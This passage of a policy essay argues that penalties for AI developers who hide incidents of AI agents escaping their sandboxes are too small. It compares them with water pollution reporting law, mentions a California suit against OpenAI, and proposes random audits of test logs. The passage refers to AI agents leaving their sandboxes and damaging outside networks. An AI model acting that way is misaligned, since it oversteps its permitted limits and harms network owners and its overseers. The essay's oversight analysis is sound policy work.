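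The penalties are also too small. In the earlier example, a developer loses $15 million in claims and customers when an escape becomes public, and the state discovers one hidden escape in five. Even if the state didn't penalize reported escapes, the penalty for hiding one would have to be at least $60 million to make reporting worthwhile. The maximum penalty for one violation of California's SB 53 is $1 million.

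Water pollution law imposes a stronger reporting duty. Evans and colleagues explain that firms will report honestly if the penalty for lying is large compared with the penalty for the violation, and if it falls on employees as well as the company. Both conditions hold for large American factories, where the typical fine for excess pollution is modest but employees who falsify a report can go to prison. AI developers face nearly the reverse incentives. A developer that admits to an escape invites lawsuits from several states and from the owners of the networks the escape damaged, while one that hides it risks only a negligible fine.

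Legislators could correct this by making the public penalty for a promptly reported escape small and the penalty for a hidden one very large. They should be more cautious about protecting developers from private claims, because a victim's losses don't shrink when the developer reports the escape. If private claims keep developers silent, a larger penalty for hiding escapes is better than making victims bear the losses.

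California's suit could even help, depending on why the state wins. If it wins mainly because OpenAI misled the public and withheld records, competitors will learn that concealment brings penalties. But they might also stop making promises about their sandboxes, which would give the public less to hold them to. Competitors will learn to admit fewer incidents if the state wins mainly by counting the ones OpenAI admitted.

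Officials would still have to check for themselves. Random inspections did little in Gujarat, where the regulator had some idea of which plants were dirty. They make more sense for AI, where a developer could report no escapes either because its agents stayed in their sandbox or because nobody looked. With about five large developers, a regulator could examine a random sample of each one's test logs every year. That would raise the chance of finding unreported escapes without concentrating on the developers that had already reported some.
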